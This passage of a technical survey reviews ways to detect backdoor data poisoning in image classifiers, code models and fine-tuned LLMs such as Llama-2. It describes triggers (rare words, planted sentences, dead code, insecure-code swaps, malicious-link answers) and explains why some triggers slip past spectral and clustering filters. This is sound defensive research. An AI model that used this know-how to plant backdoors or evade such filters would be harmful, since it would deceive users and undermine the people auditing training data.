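Some assumption is unavoidable, so Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the actual trigger first.

They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". To measure its strength, they ask how much the network's output changes when the training set contains one more example with the feature. Let $f(z; S')$ be the margin by which a network trained on a random subset $S'$ favours the label of example $z$. The output function averages this margin over examples $z$ that have the feature, and over subsets that contain exactly $k$ such examples but not $z$ itself:

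$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z; S') \;\middle|\; S' \text{ contains } k \text{ examples with } \phi,\ z \notin S'\right]$$

The strength of the feature is the increase from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed. One more photograph of the breed considerably improves the network's accuracy on it, while one more photograph containing grass or sky makes little difference.

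In one experiment, researchers put a small red square on a random 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them all as the same class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and grouped the networks by how many poisoned images they had trained on. Networks trained on more poisoned images favoured the attacker's label more strongly on other poisoned images, but their margins on clean images did not change.

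The assumption is plausible because the trigger does nothing when $k$ is 0 and works well when all $p$ poisoned examples are present, so the output function must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$. But it need not rise steeply in the narrow range where the researchers measure its slope. With 500 poisoned images, a random half of the training set contains about 250, and nearly all halves contain between 215 and 285.

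### Searching for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate the effect of every training example on every other. They use datamodels, an earlier method that predicts a network's output on example $z$ by adding up one weight for each training example in the subset:

$$f(z; S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training on example $i$ raises the margin on example $z$. The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight between examples that have it, minus the average weight of examples without it on examples with it. The second term is needed because the subsets have a fixed size, so each added example with the feature replaces one without it.

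If the trigger is the strongest feature, the poisoned examples are the group whose members support one another most. The algorithm looks for this group as follows:

1. Train many networks on random subsets and fit the weights $w_{z,i}$.
2. Guess the size of the group and start with a random group of that size.
3. Swap an example in the group for one outside it whenever this increases the support within the group, and stop when no swap helps.
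4. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several sizes.
5. Score each example by how often it ends up in a final group, giving more weight to small groups.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

An exact search provably finds the poisoned examples if the strength assumption holds by a large enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough. But it is too slow in practice, and the proof doesn't cover the swapping procedure.

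Khaddaj and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, four of which used wrong labels and four correct ones. The table shows, for four of them, how often the retrained network gave the correct answer on test images with the trigger. Inverse self-paced learning is another filter that does not use activations. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. The poison rates are those that the researchers give for each attack:

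| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 13% | 13% | not given | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Correct labels, distorted images, 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images, 10% | 52% | 57% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

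Feature strength was the only method that stayed above 83 percent in all eight tests, although inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them. The filter usually deleted 10 percent of the training images, even when at most 1.5 percent were poisoned, so in those tests at least 85 percent of the deleted images were clean. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

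These results support the idea that a filter can find poison through its effect on training, without using activations. They don't show that it would work against attacks with little separation in the activations, because none of the eight attacks was designed to reduce that separation. The amount of computation is also a serious obstacle, since each test required 100,000 trained networks.

The strength assumption failed in one of the eight tests, the attack with wrong labels and 5 percent poison. The researchers checked the assumption by using the true list of poisoned examples to calculate the trigger's effect on every training image. In the other seven tests, this effect distinguished poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but in this one the AUROC was only 0.61. A random half of the data already contained enough poison for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one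 more poisoned image changed nothing, and the trigger's strength as defined was almost zero.

When the researchers instead trained on random subsets of 30 percent, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and couldn't check the result.

The algorithm's own scores, which don't use the true list, were less accurate than these checks. Their AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96.

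A natural feature can also be stronger than the trigger. For example, training on some photographs of a rare dog breed can help a model classify the others, so a filter that deletes the examples with the strongest feature might delete these photographs.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball and the antlers are natural triggers, patterns that control a network's answer even though nobody poisoned its training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched for them systematically in 56 networks from public repositories and found 315, with at least one in every network. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the image changed the answer to the attacker's chosen class on 94 percent of 50,000 test images. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90 percent of the test reviews.

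The main cause seems to be the training data. Most triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 networks still worked more than 70 percent of the time on other networks with different architectures, which suggests that networks trained on the same images learn the same superficial features. Architecture and training settings had a smaller effect.

Activation clustering could not detect these natural triggers from silhouette scores. The researchers think this is because natural triggers use features the network learned from normal data, so the triggered images do not stand out.

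This result partly supports Khaddaj and colleagues, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature and leave no separate cluster. But it also shows that planted and natural triggers often differ in practice. The planted triggers in the six attacks that Qi and colleagues measured did produce separate groups. Activation clustering therefore seems to detect whether the network has learned the trigger as distinct from its normal features, not whether the trigger can control the network, so a low silhouette score is weak evidence that a model is safe from manipulation.

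Natural triggers pose a further problem for anyone filtering training data, because there are no poisoned examples to delete. Researchers reduced several types of natural trigger by retraining networks on images with such triggers added, which lowered accuracy by about one to two percentage points.

### Triggers along the direction of least variance

The spectral filter looks in the direction where activations vary most. Theoretical work on which triggers are most effective points the other way.

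In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), Wang, Kundu and colleagues analysed an attacker who adds the same vector to every poisoned input. For normally distributed data, they proved that the best vector of a given length points in the direction where clean data vary least. Few clean examples lie where the shifted ones land, so a classifier can learn the attacker's label for the shifted examples without making mistakes on clean ones. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift along it is enough.

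Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached the same conclusion for linear classifiers when the number of measurements per example is comparable to the number of examples. Older theory usually assumes far more examples than measurements. For a classifier trained with squared error, the average weight it puts on the trigger direction is approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\,g\,\alpha}{B + C\,g\,\alpha^2}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\lambda + \tau s^2}$$

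Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger in the training data, $s^2$ is the variance of the clean data along the trigger direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The remaining constants are positive and do not depend on the trigger. A smaller $s^2$ makes $g$ larger, and $h$ increases with $g$, so the classifier is most sensitive to a trigger in the direction of least variance. The proof assumes that the trigger direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes.

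In the formula, the weight rises and then falls as $\alpha$ grows, because very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough. Since the trigger has a fixed strength at test time, the smaller weight makes the attack less successful. Experiments with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes showed both effects, although the proofs cover only linear models.

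A worked example shows what this could mean for detectors. Suppose that the clean activations in a class have a variance of 4 in one direction, 0.04 in another and 1 in all the rest. The attacker has poisoned 10 percent of the class, and the poisoned examples lie 2 units away along the direction with a variance of 0.04. This is ten standard deviations, so the two groups hardly overlap. But the variance along the offset is only

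$$0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2^2 = 0.40$$

The top direction still has a variance of 4, so the spectral filter misses the poison completely. Whitening with the clean covariance divides the variance along the offset by 0.04, which raises it from 0.4 to 10. Every other direction then has a variance of 1, so the poison determines the top direction.

Whitening can help only if the direction that separates the poisoned examples is still in the data. Activation clustering and SPECTRE both reduce the number of dimensions first, usually keeping the directions of greatest variance. In this example, the offset direction has the lowest variance, even with the poison included, so they would discard it first. SPECTRE might still keep it, because it tries different numbers of dimensions.

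The theory doesn't prove that detectors based on the top direction must fail. Flynn and colleagues describe the direction of a trigger in the input to a linear classifier, whereas the detectors use a deep network's learned activations. Training can turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in the activations, as Tran and colleagues found with single pixels. The analysis by Wang and colleagues can apply to activations only if one treats the layers that produce them as fixed.

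There is some evidence that natural variation can hide a backdoor in activations, which is why Hayase and colleagues whitened them. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* reports that a spectral detector had an AUROC of 0.992 while the model was still learning the backdoor, but only 0.587 once it had finished, when the top direction followed the difference between the two correct answers instead. The 2018 filter would avoid this failure by analysing each class separately, but it could still follow natural variation within a class.

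## Text classifiers and code models (2020 to 2025)

Natural variation can hide poisoned examples even when a detector examines one class at a time, and text and code add more variation. Most text classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of text to turn sentences into vectors. Its activations reflect topic, grammar and style before it sees any of the suspect data. The 2018 test on film reviews avoided this problem because it used a small network without pretraining and an invented word as the trigger. Many code models also generate a name or a sentence instead of choosing a class.

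### CUBE

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, trained BERT, a widely used encoder, on film reviews with rare words as triggers. When they plotted its last hidden layer, the poisoned reviews formed a cluster apart from the clean ones. They turned this observation into a filter called CUBE:

1. Fine-tune an encoder on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Record the activations that it produces for each example.
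3. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with UMAP.
4. Group the examples with HDBSCAN.
5. For each label, keep the examples in its largest cluster and delete all others.
6. Train the final classifier on the remaining examples.

UMAP links each example to its nearest neighbours and arranges the examples in fewer dimensions to keep neighbours together. HDBSCAN then finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, can find elongated clusters and leaves isolated points unclustered.

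Activation clustering uses tests to decide whether a cluster is poison. CUBE instead assumes that each clean class forms one main cluster and that this cluster is larger than the poisoned one. On three unpoisoned datasets, filtering lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the first assumption seems to hold well enough there. Fine-tuning probably helps, because it pulls examples with the same label together. Generative models have no class labels, and Wu and colleagues found that CUBE mistook many clean examples for poison when applied to these models.

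The second assumption can fail even when most of a class is clean. Suppose an attacker poisons 10 percent of a dataset with four equal classes, choosing the examples at random and giving them all the same label. The poisoned examples make up 31 percent of the target class. If the clean 69 percent splits into three equal topics, each topic has only 23 percent of the class, so CUBE keeps the poison and deletes everything else.

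### Words, sentences, grammar and style

An attacker can blend a faint pattern into an image, but in text the attacker has to insert something or rewrite the sentence. Cui and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger, which they illustrate with a film review. The first inserts a rare word such as "mn", and the second inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". The other two rewrite the whole review, one to fit a particular grammatical pattern and the other to sound like the Bible.

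They poisoned 10 percent of each training set. CUBE used RoBERTa, another pretrained encoder, to find the poison, and BERT served as the final classifier. Each cell of the table gives attack success without a filter, after CUBE, and after a perfect filter that removes all the poison and nothing else:

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% / 16% / 12% | 100% / 100% / 8% | 100% / 1% / 1% |
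| Sentence | 100% / 24% / 15% | 100% / 5% / 8% | 100% / 1% / 1% |
| Grammar | 86% / 46% / 32% | 98% / 10% / 8% | 98% / 6% / 5% |
| Style | 77% / 22% / 29% | 70% / 6% / 4% | 82% / 5% / 5% |

In most cases CUBE came close to the perfect filter. The results for grammar and style triggers are the most useful, because a defender can't find these triggers by searching for suspicious words. On the film reviews, four other defences left attack success at no less than 88 percent for grammar and 81 percent for style, which is no better than using no filter. The encoder can represent a property that the poisoned reviews share, even though they have no particular word in common. Cui and colleagues chose RoBERTa for the filter to help with these two triggers, so a defender may want to use a different encoder for filtering than for the final model.

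The third figure in each cell is higher than one might expect from a classifier that has never seen the poison and should ignore the trigger, because rewriting a review can change its meaning. On a similarity scale where 100 means the same meaning, the rare-word reviews averaged 93 against their originals, while the biblical-style reviews averaged 59. Some of the apparent attack success therefore comes from changed or garbled text, and a filter can't remove that part.

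CUBE failed completely against the rare-word trigger in the hate-speech data, although the researchers had first seen a separate cluster with this trigger. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed at 95.1 percent, which suggests that the clean and poisoned texts ended up in one cluster and CUBE kept them all. If it had kept only a poisoned cluster, the final classifier would have seen no clean examples of the target class, and its accuracy would probably have been much lower.

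CUBE also appears to have deleted many clean news articles when the trigger was grammar or style. Accuracy was 87.6 and 87.4 percent in these tests, compared with about 91 percent after perfect filtering.

The researchers measured how well the attacks worked at poison rates from 1 to 20 percent but tested CUBE only at 10 percent. At that rate, with two classes of equal size, poisoned texts make up about 18 percent of the target class. The results therefore don't show whether CUBE can find a few dozen poisoned texts among thousands.

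### Spectral signatures without classes

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) adapted spectral signatures to networks that predict a function's name from its body. Their Java and Python datasets each contained roughly half a million functions. The triggers were dead code, which never runs or never affects the result, so a poisoned function still works normally. Fixed triggers were identical in every poisoned function, while random triggers varied in their condition, message and type of statement.

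The planted behaviour also varied. Some backdoors made the network output the name "create entry" whatever the function did. Others made it add the word "new" to the correct name, so the outputs for poisoned functions differed.

Because names are sequences of words, the researchers could not run the filter on one class at a time. They applied it to the whole dataset at once, which means that the activations also vary with everything that distinguishes one function from another. The top direction is then more likely to follow a natural difference. They replaced the single top direction with the top $k$ singular vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix $V$, and scored each example by the length of its projection onto them:

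$$s(x) = \left\lVert \left(R(x) - \bar{R}\right) V^\top \right\rVert$$

Here $R(x)$ is the activation vector for function $x$, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over all functions. With $k = 1$, this ranks the functions in the same order as the 2018 score.

The earlier example, with 10 percent poison, an offset of 5 and a natural variance of 4 in another direction, shows how a second singular vector can help. With $k = 1$, the filter uses only the direction of natural variance, and the squared scores average 4 for both clean and poisoned examples. The second singular vector points along the offset, so with $k = 2$ the squared scores average 5.25 for clean examples and 25.25 for poisoned ones.

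A larger $k$ is not always better, because each additional direction also adds natural variation to the scores. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found cases where recall was low with one direction and rose sharply, though not steadily, with more. They chose $k = 10$.

They attribute the need for several vectors to the complexity of the triggers, which may change the activations in many directions at once, unlike a single-pixel trigger. The lack of classes could also explain it, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

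### The choice of activations

An image classifier has one obvious vector to inspect, the output of a late layer. The code networks had an encoder that read the function and a decoder that predicted its name one word at a time. For each word, an attention mechanism gave the decoder a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, called a context vector, so a function had as many context vectors as its predicted name had words.

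Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared two choices of $R(x)$. One was the encoder's final output. For the other, they scored every context vector and gave the function its highest score. They tested both on a network that reads code as a sequence of words and on one that reads paths through the code's syntax tree, which describes how the parts of a program fit together. The table shows the share of poisoned Java functions that the filter found when it deleted 1.5 times the true poison rate:

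| Network | Planted behaviour and trigger | Poison rate | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequence | Same name, fixed trigger | 1% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Word sequence | Same name, random trigger | 1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Word sequence | Same name, random trigger | 5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Word sequence | Added word, random trigger | 5% | 98.6% | 6.7% |
| Syntax tree | Same name, fixed trigger | 1% | 0% | 64.5% |
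| Syntax tree | Same name, random trigger | 5% | 6.0% | 96.0% |
| Syntax tree | Added word, random trigger | 5% | 4.1% | 93.0% |

Neither choice works everywhere. In the syntax-tree network, the encoder's output is a plain average over paths, so a few paths through the dead code hardly change it. Attention can give those paths more weight, which explains why the context vectors did much better there.

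Averaging can hide a backdoor in the decoder too. When the researchers averaged the context vectors of each function in the word-sequence network, the filter found nearly all the poison that produced "create entry" but less than 5 percent of the poison that added "new". The added word occupies only one position, so most of the vectors in the average belong to the correct name.

The filter also needs activations that depend on what the network has learned. When applied to the vectors that represent individual words at the network's input, it found at most 3.6 percent of the poisoned functions. Raw pixels similarly failed to separate poisoned images.

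High recall again did not guarantee that the backdoor disappeared. At a 5 percent poisoning rate in the syntax-tree network, the filter removed 96.0 percent of the functions with random triggers, but the attack still worked 31.6 percent of the time after retraining.

Later results with a larger model were less favourable to using many singular vectors. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) applied the spectral signature filter to a code-completion model with 350 million parameters, averaging its last hidden layer over all tokens. Discarding 2 percent of the training data removed 31 percent of the poison for one attack and more than half for each of the others. Using up to ten singular vectors did not make the filter significantly more precise than using one.

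### Tuning the settings

A defender who uses spectral signatures on code has to choose which model supplies the activations, how many singular vectors to use and what share of the data to delete. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested how much these choices matter, using models that summarize a Python function in one sentence. The backdoor made the model describe any function containing the trigger as one that loads safely from disk.

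The study tested 28 combinations of seven values of $k$ between 1 and 50, two deletion rates (10 and 15 percent) and activations from two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. It tried each combination against three kinds of trigger (fixed dead code, random dead code and adaptive triggers, which depend on the surrounding code) at poison rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. The resulting 252 tests took 1,260 hours of GPU time.

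They compared the best combination for each attack with the usual default, which takes $k = 10$ and deletes 1.5 times the poison rate. At 1 percent poison, the default already reduced attack success to zero for all three triggers. The results at higher rates were:

| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, default | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
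| Random | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The paper reports that the default was not the best choice in six of the nine cases, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points across those six. They include the adaptive trigger at 1 percent, where attack success was zero either way. Across all nine cases, the average improvement is about 28 points.

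Even this figure is more than a defender should expect. The researchers picked the best settings after planting the backdoor, retraining the model and measuring attack success with the trigger. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so can't make that measurement.

The most consistent pattern was that detection needed more singular vectors when less of the data was poisoned. At 1 percent poison, attack success averaged 11 percent with $k$ of 10 or more and 98 percent with $k$ of 3 or less. The formula for the added variance suggests that this is because rarer poison produces a weaker direction, which may rank well below the first few. An offset of 20 units adds a variance of 4 at 1 percent poison and 36 at 10 percent.

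Le and colleagues also recommend a small $k$ at higher poison rates, but the evidence for this is weak. Small values of $k$ did better by only 6 points at 5 percent poison and by less than 2 points at 10 percent, well within the margins of error.

No single model gave the best activations for all triggers. On average, CodeBERT's worked better for fixed and random triggers, and CodeT5's for adaptive ones. On adaptive triggers, the filter tended to miss longer functions with more branches and loops when it used CodeBERT's activations, and shorter, simpler functions when it used CodeT5's. This suggests that ordinary properties of the code, such as its length, affect the outlier scores. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested older networks without such pretraining, and with the right activations the filter found nearly all the fixed and random triggers at a 5 percent poisoning rate. But the tasks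 also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining caused the worse results.

### Choosing without knowing the poison

Since the best $k$ depends on the poison rate, Le and colleagues suggest a way to tell high rates from low ones. If the attacker has poisoned both the training and test data, a backdoored model scores unusually well because it gives the attacker's answer on the poisoned test examples. In their experiments, a score for overlap with the expected summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26 at 10 percent poison, but stayed between 17.4 and 19.5 at 1 percent. A score far above published results would therefore suggest heavy poisoning. The method requires a published score for the same task and fails if the test data is clean.

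They also looked for a quick way to compare settings without retraining the model each time. Recall, which researchers often use, was a poor guide to attack success after filtering, with a rank correlation of 0.31 over all the tests. The share of the remaining data that was clean did better, at 0.76, which makes sense because the backdoor depends on how much poison is left. Calculating either figure requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare filters, but a defender can't use them to tune one.

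The clean share isn't fully reliable either. In a smaller test with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, Le and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the data with random triggers. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 100 to 50 percent, although the clean share was 99.9568 percent in both cases. Fixed triggers worked every time at both settings. All the attack success rates in this test are multiples of 12.5 percent, so it may have used very few triggered functions.

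### Poison without a trigger

The random triggers and the biblical style show that poisoned examples don't need identical text to be detectable, as long as they share something that the network represents. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested detection on poisoned examples that share no trigger. The models in the study turn task descriptions into Python code. For some training examples, the attacker replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job and leaves the description unchanged. This is poisoning but not a backdoor in the usual sense, since the model can produce insecure code in response to an ordinary request.

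Improta fine-tuned three models on 1,200 examples, of which 60 to 240 were poisoned, and applied spectral signatures to the encoder's output. These are the F1 scores:

| Poison rate | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 15% | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The best F1, 0.34, is hardly better than the 0.33 that flagging every example would give at 20 percent poison. The filter was more selective than that, since half of the examples it flagged for CodeT5+ were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned examples. At 5 percent poison, it found 28 percent of the poisoned examples, and six of every seven examples it flagged were clean.

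The shortfall is partly due to how few examples the filter flagged. The published figures imply that it flagged about 10 percent of the CodeT5+ data at each poisoning rate. With 20 percent of the data poisoned, even a perfect ranking would have let it catch only half of the poisoned examples, for an F1 of 0.67.

Spectral signatures need a shared feature. In the earlier example with two round clouds, the poisoned 5 percent all lie six standard deviations away in the same direction and add a variance of 1.71, enough to determine the top direction. If the shifts instead spread evenly over 50 directions and cancel on average, they add only

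$$\frac{0.05 \times 6^2}{50} = 0.036$$

in each. Every poisoned example has moved just as far, but the top direction hardly changes. K-means has the same difficulty, because the poisoned examples no longer gather around a common centre.

The filter in this experiment may have had no individual shifts to detect. The attacker changed only the code, and the encoder reads only the description, so two examples with the same description produce the same encoder output whether or not their code is secure. The filter could succeed only if training changed how the encoder represents the kinds of task the attacker had chosen.

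Activation clustering did little better. Improta tried four combinations of dimension reduction and clustering, and the best F1 scores at 20 percent poisoning were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5. On unpoisoned data, one combination flagged 61 percent of the examples and another flagged 1 percent, so a defender could not have relied on the size of the flagged group to detect poisoning.

The experiment's dataset is small compared with the half a million functions in the 2020 study. Improta measured the quality of the generated code and the accuracy of detection, but not how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code. Some of the poison may have been hard to detect because the models had learned little from it.

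Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known security flaws, did better than both activation methods, with an F1 of 0.40 at 5 percent poison and 0.70 at 20 percent. It needs no trained model and examines the part of each example that the attacker changed. But it flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples in the unpoisoned dataset, and it can find only the kinds of flaws that someone has written a rule for.

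## Filtering the fine-tuning data of generative language models (2024 to 2026)

Like Semgrep, filters for generative language models have come to rely on the output that the attacker changed. An early filter clusters hidden activations, while two later ones use gradients, which also depend on the answer in each training example.

### One vector per example

A defender who wants to cluster free-form training data has to choose a token, a layer and a comparison group.

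In models such as Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a trigger at the end of a question can affect only the few tokens that follow. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice for detection, because the model predicts the start of the answer from its activations. But if the backdoor adds a link after a correct answer, the first word of the answer is the same with and without the trigger. Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose one but dilutes the signal. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, inputs from CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, average 467 tokens. If a trigger changes the activations of four of them, the average moves by less than 1 percent of that change.

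Defenders usually use the last layer, for the same reason as in classifiers. The comparison group is harder to choose because, without class labels, the defender has to compare each example with the whole dataset, where differences in topic and type of question are part of the natural variation.

### Hidden-state clustering on Llama-2

Wu and colleagues adapted CUBE, the clustering filter for text classifiers, to Llama-2-7B. They poisoned 10 percent of four question-answering datasets. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or two words that had to appear in different parts of the prompt, and every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. To filter the data, they fine-tuned the model on it for one pass, recorded the last hidden state for each example and clustered the whole dataset.

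CUBE flagged all the poisoned examples in these tests, but also many clean ones. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on WebQA, a set of 3,401 questions, CUBE's precision was about 35 percent. Removing the 340 poisoned examples meant deleting about 960 in total, including a fifth of the clean questions.

Attack success fell to zero, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell further in the original experiments by Wu and colleagues, by 8 to 9 points. With Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, it fell by 17 to 21 points. For that model, the filter's precision on WebQA was about 14 percent, hardly better than picking examples at random, and it deleted more than two thirds of the dataset. Attack success was still zero, but that is weak evidence of detection because the filter removed so much of the data.

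A plot of the hidden states suggests why CUBE deletes so much clean data. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the poisoned examples lay apart from the clean ones, as the assumption of latent separability requires, but the clean examples formed two clusters far from each other. CUBE keeps only the largest cluster, so it would delete at least one of the clean ones.

### From activations to gradients

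The gradient of a training example tells the training algorithm how to change each weight to make the model's answer more like the one in the data. For the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, Zhao and colleagues point out that the gradient is a sum with one term for each of the $T$ tokens:

$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the vector of activations at position $t$, and $r_t$ is the model's error there. The error is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the actual next token. The gradient therefore contains the same activations that CUBE uses, weighted by the model's error at each position.

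This weighting matters most before fine-tuning. A model that hasn't been trained on the poisoned data hasn't learned to treat "cf" in a question as special, so its activations contain little sign of a backdoor. But it assigns a low probability to a malicious link after a correct answer, so the link produces large errors. Gradient filters can therefore use the original model and skip the extra training pass that CUBE needs.

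It also means that gradient filters detect something different from earlier methods. Tran and colleagues looked for the trace a trigger leaves in a network that has learned the backdoor. A gradient filter mostly measures how unusual the training answer is to a model that hasn't learned the backdoor, so its success is weak evidence about how a trained model represents one.

### Clustering gradients: GraCeFul

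GraCeFul, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, has these steps:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient $g_i$ for each example. It has $v$ rows, one per vocabulary entry, and $d$ columns, one per activation.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves.
3. Keep only the lowest frequencies, an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns.
4. Reduce the result to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
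5. Split the dataset into two clusters according to the angles between these vectors.
6. Delete the smaller cluster.

As a formula, the vector for example $i$ is

$$h_i = \mathrm{PCA}_{32}\!\left(\mathrm{DCT}(g_i)\left[:\tfrac{v}{8},\, :\tfrac{d}{8}\right]\right)$$

In Llama-2-7B, $g_i$ has 131 million entries, and step 3 reduces them to about 2 million.

In the original experiments on Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul reduced attack success to zero in every test, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points. F1 was 93 to 94 percent on WebQA and at least 99 percent on the other three datasets. Filtering CoQA took 40 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for CUBE and about four hours for the fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues got similar F1 scores when they repeated the tests. On WebQA with rare-word triggers, GraCeFul missed 39 of the 340 poisoned examples but deleted no clean ones. In one test on FreebaseQA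 that used a sentence as the trigger, attack success was 0.3 percent after filtering and accuracy fell by nearly 8 points.

Wu and colleagues attribute the separation to the simplicity of the backdoor, which maps many questions to one response, while clean training data maps many questions to many answers. They cite earlier findings that a network learns such a simple mapping faster and that the difference shows up at low frequencies.

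The method's result is clearer than the role of frequency in producing it. In its standard form, the cosine transform is a rotation, which leaves all distances and angles between gradients unchanged, so any benefit must come from the part of the transformed gradient that the method keeps. "Low frequency" here partly means a pattern that changes slowly from one vocabulary entry to the next, and the order of those entries has little to do with their meaning. Wu and colleagues did not compare the method with a version without the transform. They did vary the clustering algorithm, which made little difference, and the layer, which mattered a lot. Gradients from the first attention layer left attack success between 60 and 99 percent.

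### Scoring each gradient alone: GradSentry

GraCeFul always deletes a cluster, even from clean data. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned WebQA data, it removed 48 percent of the examples. Their own method, GradSentry, scores each example independently.

It takes an eighth of the rows and columns of the output-layer gradient, without a cosine transform, and computes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$. These measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of 16 perpendicular directions. The score is the entropy of their relative sizes:

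$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

$\bar H$ is close to 0 if one singular value dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equal. The method plots the distribution of the scores, places a threshold in the valley between the low and high peaks, and deletes everything that scores above it. If there is no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

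The table compares the three filters for rare-word triggers at a poison rate of 10 percent. Each cell gives recall, F1, and the share of examples that the filter deleted from an unpoisoned version of the dataset:

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 52.3% / 20.6% | 88.5% / 93.9% / 47.5% | 100% / 71.5% / 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 39.7% / 33.8% | 100% / 100% / 4.3% | 100% / 99.8% / 0.1% |
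| CoQA | 100% / 33.4% / 43.2% | 100% / 100% / 22.4% | 100% / 99.6% / 0.1% |
| NQ (search queries) | 100% / 70.8% / 8.8% | 99.4% / 99.7% / 8.3% | 100% / 97.6% / 0.6% |

On WebQA, GradSentry's precision was about 56 percent, so it deleted roughly 270 clean questions. Attack success after GradSentry was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

The main advantage of separate scores is that they work at any poison rate. Zhao and colleagues varied the rate from 1 to 90 percent, and GradSentry found all the poison every time. When more than half of the data was poisoned, its average F1 was 98.8 percent, while the two clustering methods fell to 50 percent or less. At rates up to 5 percent, its average F1 was 82 percent, because the same number of false alarms lowers F1 more when there is less poison to find.

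### Two explanations of the same gradients

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high entropy to poisoned examples training the model on two tasks at once. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model learned in pretraining, so its gradient has a few dominant directions. A poisoned example trains the model to produce both the normal answer and the response to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

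GradSentry's measurements are compatible with GraCeFul's, even though they seem to contradict the account by Wu and colleagues, in which the backdoor is the simpler mapping. GraCeFul compares examples with one another, while GradSentry measures the spread within a single example. If every poisoned gradient contains the same dozen extra directions, poisoned gradients will resemble one another and each will have high entropy. The malicious sentence could cause both effects because it adds the same several tokens to every poisoned answer.

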